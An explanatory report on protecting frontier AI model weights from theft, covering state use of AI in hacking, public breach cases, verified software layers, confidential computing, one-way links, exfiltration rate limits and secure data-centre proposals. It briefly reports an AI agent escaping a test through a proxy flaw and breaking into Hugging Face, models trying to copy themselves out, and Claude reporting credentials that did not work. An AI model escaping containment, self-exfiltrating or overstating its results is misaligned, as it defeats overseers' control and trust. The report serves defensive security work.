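Nevo found that OpenAI's 2025 framework did not commit the company to any concrete security measures, even for models that would make chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely. OpenAI's security chief contributed to the SL5 draft, but Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors don't necessarily endorse it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), other developers have made no public security commitments.

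Models may also become a threat from inside the laboratory. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but leave specific defences for later drafts. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of dangerous behaviour by its own models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

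### How states use AI to break in

States already use commercial models in their cyber operations. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and some of the credentials Claude reported obtaining didn't work.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes similar, later cases. The attackers that the company had stopped over the previous six months included suspected state-sponsored groups. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, one was a Russian-speaking operator who spied on Ukrainian and European government targets and used AI to keep malware from being detected. Anthropic linked this operator to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group.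 Two people whom Anthropic described as undergraduates in Hunan, China, used teams of AI agents against about 50 organisations and obtained citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency.

The Hunan case is a problem for RAND's categories, which rank attackers partly by how many people they have. Two students using AI agents attacked so many organisations that the work might once have needed a sizeable team. Attacking 50 organisations is still very different from getting into one that is well defended, and nothing suggests that the students could have stolen a leading model's weights. But a state that already has thousands of skilled people can use agents too. Anthropic sees only what people do with its own models, so its reports can't show what states do with models they run themselves.

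### Break-ins at AI companies

Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Weights have leaked, however. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online soon after the company had shared it with approved researchers, and in 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a model. The people responsible seem to have had permission to use the weights, and access controls can stop such people only if they also prevent copying.

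Other incidents involved AI companies' secrets or customers. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres. The New York Times reported in 2024 that an intruder had read discussions in an internal OpenAI forum in 2023 but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. The table adds some older and newer cases.

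| Company | What happened | Software flaw involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Google, disclosed in 2010 | Attackers tricked employees and used a browser flaw to steal trade secrets | Yes |
| Google, 2022–2023 | Ding copied files to a personal account | No |
| Meta, 2023 | Weights leaked after the company shared them | No |
| OpenAI, 2023 | An intruder read an internal forum | Not public |
| Microsoft, 2023–2024 | Midnight Blizzard guessed the password of an old test account and read executives' email | No |
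| Mistral, 2024 | A customer's employee leaked weights | No |
| OpenAI, 2025 | An intruder took customers' details from an analytics supplier | Apparently not |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | An OpenAI agent escaped a test through an unknown flaw and broke in | Yes |

Software flaws played a part in two of the seven cases with a known cause, or 29%. Even if these cases were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from 4% to 71%. They include only incidents that someone noticed and made public, so they are not a random sample.

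### How many attacks depend on software flaws?

RAND's list of 38 routes gives another rough estimate. Seven of them (18%) exploit a software flaw by definition: the four ways of running unauthorised code, two kinds of flaw in access control, and existing flaws in machine-learning software. Another four often involve a software flaw: gaining extra permissions after a break-in, making a model run harmful code, reaching an isolated network, and using outside code built into the laboratory's own. Including those brings the total to 11 routes (29%).

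Neither figure is the share of attacks that use a flaw, because attackers combine routes. If an attack took four steps and each used one of the 38 routes at random, the chance that at least one step relied on one of the seven would be

1 − (31/38)⁴ ≈ 0.56

Real attackers don't choose at random, and RAND notes that running malicious code is a key tool for stealing credentials and compromising suppliers, so the true share could be higher. The 2010 attack on Google shows how hard such cases are to classify. It involved both phishing, in which attackers trick people into opening harmful messages, and software flaws. RAND describes it as a phishing campaign but lists it among attacks on software flaws.

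Many attacks may therefore use a software flaw at some point, but far fewer may need one, because an attacker who can't find a flaw may be able to bribe an employee or steal a password instead. RAND warns that extra protection against unauthorised code doesn't make up for weak protection against spies or physical intrusion.

Public cases can't show what share of successful break-ins use a software flaw, because some kinds of attack are much easier to discover than others. Suppose that half of them do, but victims discover and disclose only one in ten of those, compared with four in ten of the rest. Software flaws would then account for 20% of public cases. Public cases could also overstate the share, since a failed exploit may crash a machine and leave evidence, while an employee who photographs a screen leaves none. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast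 majority of well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public.

In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) counts any unauthorised copying of a leading model's weights as a "critical safety incident". If governments required laboratories to report such incidents and how the attackers got in, investigators could at least compare the routes used in the thefts that laboratories detect.

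## Which parts of a laboratory could be rebuilt, and what that would protect

AI laboratories train and run their models on clusters of thousands of computers joined by fast networks. In each computer, ordinary processors manage the work and accelerators do most of the arithmetic. Some layers of such a cluster have rebuilt or verified versions, but no one has made public such a version of the accelerator drivers or machine-learning libraries, which handle the model's weights directly.

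| Layer | Rebuilt or verified version | Who uses it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and firmware | Memory tags; CHERI, mostly experimental | Apple and some server owners | New accelerator features take years |
| Accelerator drivers | Only small drivers for other devices | seL4 projects | Large, often closed code |
| Hypervisor | Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine | Amazon's cloud customers | Runs on one type of processor |
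| Operating system | seL4 | A carmaker and defence projects | Little server software |
| Cluster scheduler | A research prototype on seL4 | Nobody in production | Jobs start and stop constantly |
| Machine-learning libraries | Proofs for some small C libraries | No laboratory has said so | Researchers keep changing the code |
| Staff devices | Macs with memory tags | Apple's customers | Stolen logins still work |
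| Buildings | Rooms built for state secrets | Governments and contractors | Construction takes years |

Thiergart and colleagues, who drafted the SL5 standard, want accelerator chips to accept only firmware (built-in software) that the manufacturer has signed. They also want each chip to block the host computer from accessing its memory, even if an attacker fully controls the host.

Accelerators like these would make driver flaws less dangerous. An intruder who took over the driver could stop the work but couldn't read the weights directly from the accelerator's memory. The intruder might still leak data by combining permitted operations. Thiergart and colleagues see two possible remedies. One is to let the accelerator run only an approved sequence of operations, as Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, does. The other is for the laboratory to merge each workload into a few large programs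 and verify that these can't leak data. The second approach needs no help from the chip maker, but it makes the software harder to write.

Few people have tried seL4 on large servers. Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney reports in the seL4 Foundation's 2026 conference abstracts that the current way of sharing one seL4 kernel between several cores can add about 50% overhead to critical operations. Zhu has also built Carrels, a prototype that starts, stops and moves small services on seL4 while the system is running. A cluster scheduler has to do much the same on a far larger scale.

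Proving a scheduler's code correct would not fix bad settings. Red Hat, which sells software for managing clusters, warns that finding every flaw in the code hardly matters if the cluster's permissions are too generous. An easier protection is to allow only signed programs to run on the computers that hold model weights. An intruder who controls the scheduler could still delay or cancel jobs, but couldn't introduce a new program.

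Machine-learning libraries are a harder case because researchers, and increasingly AI agents, change them all the time. The software that serves a finished model can stay fixed for longer, so verifying it is more realistic.

Staff devices could run familiar software on top of a small kernel. LionsOS, the modular system built on the seL4 kernel, can now run Windows in a virtual machine on x86 computers, although seL4's proofs are weakest on x86.

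Secure buildings can be built without inventing anything new. Thiergart and colleagues start from the US government's rules for rooms that hold state secrets, and add shielded racks because computers give off radio signals that can reveal data. The shielding must reduce the power of these signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. FAI's *Data center security standards for AI* finds that standards for ordinary data centres rarely require enough protection of this kind.

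### Amazon's verified isolation layer

A hypervisor keeps the virtual machines on one computer separate from each other. In June 2026 Amazon made its Nitro Isolation Engine available on every machine it rents out that has its new Graviton5 processor. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi calls the result the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, but most of the hypervisor is unchanged.

The old hypervisor still creates, schedules and moves virtual machines, according to The Mainstream's *AWS launches Graviton5 with 192 cores and formally verified VM isolation technology*. The new engine sits beneath it and controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can reach. Any operation by the old hypervisor that affects a customer's memory, processor state or devices must go through the engine, so an attacker who takes over the old hypervisor can't read customers'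 data unless the engine allows it. Boeing's engineers similarly put seL4 beneath the helicopter's old software.

Amazon's team wrote the Nitro Isolation Engine in Rust and planned from the start to prove it correct. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) reports proofs that the engine behaves as specified, that one virtual machine's private data stays hidden from others, and that operations on one machine leave another's private data unchanged. The models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines in December 2025 and more than 330,000 by the following June. The team also proved the correctness of the locks that coordinate work on several cores, whereas seL4 still has no finished multicore proof.

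So far, the verification covers the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. It assumes that the hardware and the Rust compiler are correct, but researchers found two old flaws in that compiler in late 2026. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. Such inspection can reveal gaps in verification, as it did when Symbolic Software discovered the skipped proofs in libcrux by reading public code.

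Amazon deals separately with leaks through shared hardware. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, customers never share a core's threads or its two nearest levels of cache. This prevents leaks through those parts without any proof about timing, but it doesn't prevent leaks through other hardware that customers share.

Graviton5 is a general-purpose processor, so the engine doesn't protect weights while an accelerator is using them. A laboratory could use the engine sooner for key storage, gateways, or the isolated environments where AI agents run code. Amazon also designed the wider Nitro system so that its own staff can't reach customers' data. That helps a laboratory whose weights are on Amazon's machines, if the design works as Amazon describes.

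### Keeping unencrypted weights on a few machines

A laboratory can keep its weights encrypted everywhere except on the machines that use them. This requires confidential computing, in which the processor isolates a virtual machine's memory so that even the hypervisor can't read it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two uses for it in AI services, protecting customers' data and protecting the model itself. In outline, it works like this:

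1. The laboratory stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key in a separate key store.
2. When a machine starts, its processor records a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key built into the chip.
3. The key store checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
4. If both are correct, the key store sends the decryption key in a form that only this machine can read.

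Anyone who steals a disk from the storage system then gets only encrypted data. This matters for checkpoints, the copies of a model that a laboratory saves during training so that it can resume after a failure. FAI points out that these copies are portable and that existing standards don't protect them well enough.

Encrypting the weights makes the key extremely valuable. A typical key is 32 bytes, so no practical limit on outgoing data could stop it from leaving. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want accelerators to keep keys in a separate secure part of the chip that the host can't access. The key store is also a good candidate for a full rebuild. It has few functions and its rules rarely change, so a proof could cover most of it, and *a*, the rate at which developers add flaws, could be close to zero.

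The signed fingerprint shows which software started, not whether that software has flaws. If the protected machine runs Linux, an attacker may be able to break into Linux and read the weights after the machine has decrypted them. Alexander Weidinger of Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, is replacing Linux with seL4 in such machines. Weidinger has also replaced the usual start-up software with a much smaller program and is now adding the signed fingerprints. The 2026 conference programme included a live demonstration on AMD hardware. AMD's processors use the x86 design, for which seL4 has no confidentiality proof, so for now the main benefit is far less code to attack.

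In February 2026 Anthropic listed two related ideas among its possible security projects. One was to study whether confidential computing could protect all of its model development. The other was a trial in which everyone, including researchers, would use models through an interface, without direct access to the raw weights. The company chose other projects. The interface is worth reconsidering because it would reduce the number of programs and people that need to handle the weights.

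### One-way links

A data diode has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so data can't travel backwards through it, whatever software an attacker controls. A laboratory could use one diode to bring updates into an isolated network and another to send security logs out. The receiver can't signal that data is missing, so the sender has to transmit extra copies. An incoming diode also doesn't stop malicious data from entering.

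A model that serves people has to receive questions and send answers. Two data diodes, each of which passes traffic in only one direction, can carry the questions and answers separately, but an attacker could still hide stolen data in the answers. The laboratory can then inspect and limit what leaves at a single place, the outgoing diode.

People who work on isolated networks often need the internet too. Andrew Ruef of the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, has built a "display diode" that lets them use both from one desk. A small program running on the seL4 kernel controls what passes between the two sides and is the only software with access to both. The security depends on that program, the kernel and the hardware, so it is weaker than that of a physical diode. But without the display diode, people have to walk to another terminal, and many would look for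 a way around the rule separating the networks.

### How long would it take to copy the weights?

Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and all data leaving the protected machines must pass through a one-megabit-per-second link. Copying the weights would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, but this result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Time needed |
|---|---|
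| None | 93 days |
| The link carries one gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| Each of 10,000 servers has its own one-megabit link | 13 minutes |
| A copy a quarter of the size is still useful | 23 days |
| The thief uses only a tenth of the link to avoid notice | 2.5 years |

The limit must therefore apply to all the machines together, not to each one. There must also be no other route, such as a backup, a cloud partner's copy or a portable drive.

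Ninety-three days protects the weights only if somebody notices the theft in that time. If the defenders have an independent chance *d* of noticing it on any given day, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability

(1 − d)⁹³

This is less than 1% for *d* = 5%, but 39% for *d* = 1%. A slow link should also make *d* larger. FAI warns that ordinary monitoring methods may not keep up with the amount of data in an AI cluster, but a one-megabit-per-second link carries at most 10.8 gigabytes a day, which is little enough to record and examine in full.

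Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes the best-known real version, introduced in May 2025. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, and its security systems can block unusual traffic. The company called these limits "preliminary" and expected eventually to lower them until a thief would struggle to copy the weights before being detected. It also said that setting the limits had forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems. It didn't publish the limits, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for its models.

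The hardware limit that Thiergart and colleagues propose works only if the weights are much larger than the useful output. At four bytes a token, one megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens a second. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, that is enough for about 600 people at once, which would suit a research team but not a public service with millions of customers.

AI agents doing research could use up that capacity much faster than people. Thiergart and colleagues haven't yet worked out what the limit should be, but they suggest keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside the protected area and sending out only its conclusions. The strongest model could also write general plans for less capable models outside to carry out.

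Gateways need careful building because attackers can reach them. OpenAI's agent escaped in July through a proxy, which is a kind of gateway. Anthropic now has a stricter default for tests of hacking ability, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The test environment has no internet access and only one outside connection, to the model being tested, and the login keys for that connection are kept outside the environment. A gateway that permits only one connection has much less code to verify than a general proxy.

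### What rebuilt software can't stop

A verified gateway will carry out a harmful request from a bribed employee if the rules permit it. Rebuilding can still help by limiting how many employees could do serious damage. As an invented example, say a state has a one-in-1,000 chance of recruiting any given employee. If 1,000 people can each copy the weights alone, the chance of recruiting at least one is 63%. If only 20 can, it falls to 2%. If copying the weights takes any two of those 20 acting together, it is about one in 5,000. These figures understate the risk, because a real intelligence service would choose its targets carefully and could recruit people who know each other, but they illustrate why isolation and staff vetting work best together.

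Stolen credentials cause a similar problem, because a program can't distinguish a thief with a valid login from the real user. Provos found that hardware login keys, blocked outbound connections and lists of approved programs would together have hindered about 65% of the break-ins in a set of public cases. Google has reported no successful phishing of an employee's login since it introduced hardware keys around 2010. Provos also recommends that staff get access to sensitive data only when a separate system confirms a current reason, such as an assigned support ticket. For model weights, the reason could be an approved training job.

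Altered hardware can defeat the security of every layer above it. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. If an attacker altered ten chips in a delivery of 100,000, a laboratory that tested 1,000 at random would have less than a 10% chance of picking even one of them. The test would also have to detect the alteration. Sampling is better at finding widespread defects than a few chips altered for one customer. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the US government map the supply chains of AI data centres and discourage the use of Chinese components. That might reduce the risk, but parts from friendly countries can also have flaws or be handled by an adversary before delivery.

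Confidential computing on today's accelerators may also fail against someone who can open the machine, so laboratories still need guards, locked racks and tamper detection.

### Proposals for new secure data centres

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings that would meet SL5 and says that they "can be implemented today using proven technologies". In 2024, RAND's view was that SL5 was not yet possible, but the new proposal has a narrower purpose, as these centres would only run finished models. They would combine data diodes, strict separation between parts and formally verified communication between those parts. They would also have fixed software, limited network connections and limited physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and wants detailed design to begin.

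Anthropic's doubts about isolated networks in May concerned its main workflows, which are much harder to isolate than a finished model. Anthropic has used its prototype mainly to test how much isolation would reduce productivity, and has started putting the necessary controls into its working systems. It has also added goals for physical and computing-platform security as it builds more of its own data centres. It hopes to make most of the security improvements on its broader list by July 2027.

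The cost of a secure centre depends mainly on how much computing it has to protect. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a US government centre for testing models, with its own high-security computers. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, or $490 million to $1.05 billion over the first five years. Nevo's much larger proposal would cost tens of billions. FAS's estimate also covers staff and evaluation work, so the two figures don't measure the cost of security alone.

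Common standards are at an early stage. In its draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, published in July 2026, the US standards agency NIST looks for gaps in the protection of AI data centres. It also scheduled workshop talks that month on the SL5 draft and on RAND's SL3 work (NIST, 2026). Senator Mark Warner's bills would impose federal oversight on the most advanced models and their data centres, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

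### Objections to rebuilding

The most immediate objection is that models may become dangerous before new chips and buildings are ready. A laboratory that waits for perfect hardware leaves its current weights exposed. One that moves its security engineers to a long project may neglect ordinary weaknesses, which is the reason Anthropic gave for postponing its prototype. But if laboratories order nothing until the need is obvious, the new chips and buildings will arrive even later.

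Isolation can also slow research. If it made a laboratory 20% slower, a year's work would take 15 months. If a theft would erase the laboratory's six-month lead over its competitors, isolation would have to cut the yearly chance of theft by more than 50 percentage points to make up for the three-month delay. This calculation counts only the laboratory's lead, not the harm that a stolen model could do to everyone else. If laboratories reason this way, that may help to explain why rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones* finds that the industry is investing too little in security.

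New security software may be immature, as the critical flaw in seL4's x86 virtual-machine support showed. Owners can reduce this risk by leaving the old controls in place behind the new ones and by using AI to look for flaws in the parts that haven't been proved correct.

Dependence on a few suppliers is harder to avoid. If every laboratory bought the same verified gateway, one flaw or one corrupt employee at the supplier could expose them all. For links between buildings, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies, so that a flaw in one company's device isn't enough to expose the data. A second supplier is realistic for a small device with a clear specification, but hardly realistic for a leading AI accelerator.

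### Rebuild everything, or isolate the old systems?

The best argument for rebuilding everything is that isolation does little against an intruder who has already reached the programs that use the weights. Those programs need the weights unencrypted, so a flaw in a driver or library can expose them. A slow outgoing link delays the theft of a terabyte of weights, but a one-megabyte description of a new training method would pass through a one-megabit-per-second link in eight seconds. The intruder could also sabotage the model without sending anything out. Only better code inside the protected area would reduce these dangers directly, and AI is reducing the work needed to write such code and prove it correct.

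Supporters of isolation point to the amount of old code a laboratory would have to replace, which includes Linux as well as drivers and research software that change every week. Provos suggests asking what an attacker could do after finding *any* bug, rather than which bugs an attacker will find. A small core that controls memory, keys and outgoing data can limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet. Amazon has shown that a company can put such a core beneath an old system and keep that system in service.

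Isolation is the better place to start for preventing the theft of weights, because it needs much less new code and a limit enforced by hardware still works when the software behind it fails. A laboratory could then replace or formally verify most of the software on the machines that serve finished models, which is a reasonable goal because that software changes less often.

Training systems will probably depend on old code for longer, which leaves them open to sabotage. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, and the company now signs all the tokens that pass between its internal systems. The signatures have exposed one rare, harmless error. These checks could reveal that someone had swapped or altered a model after training. But if an intruder had corrupted the model during training, its answers would still come from the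 expected weights and the check would pass.
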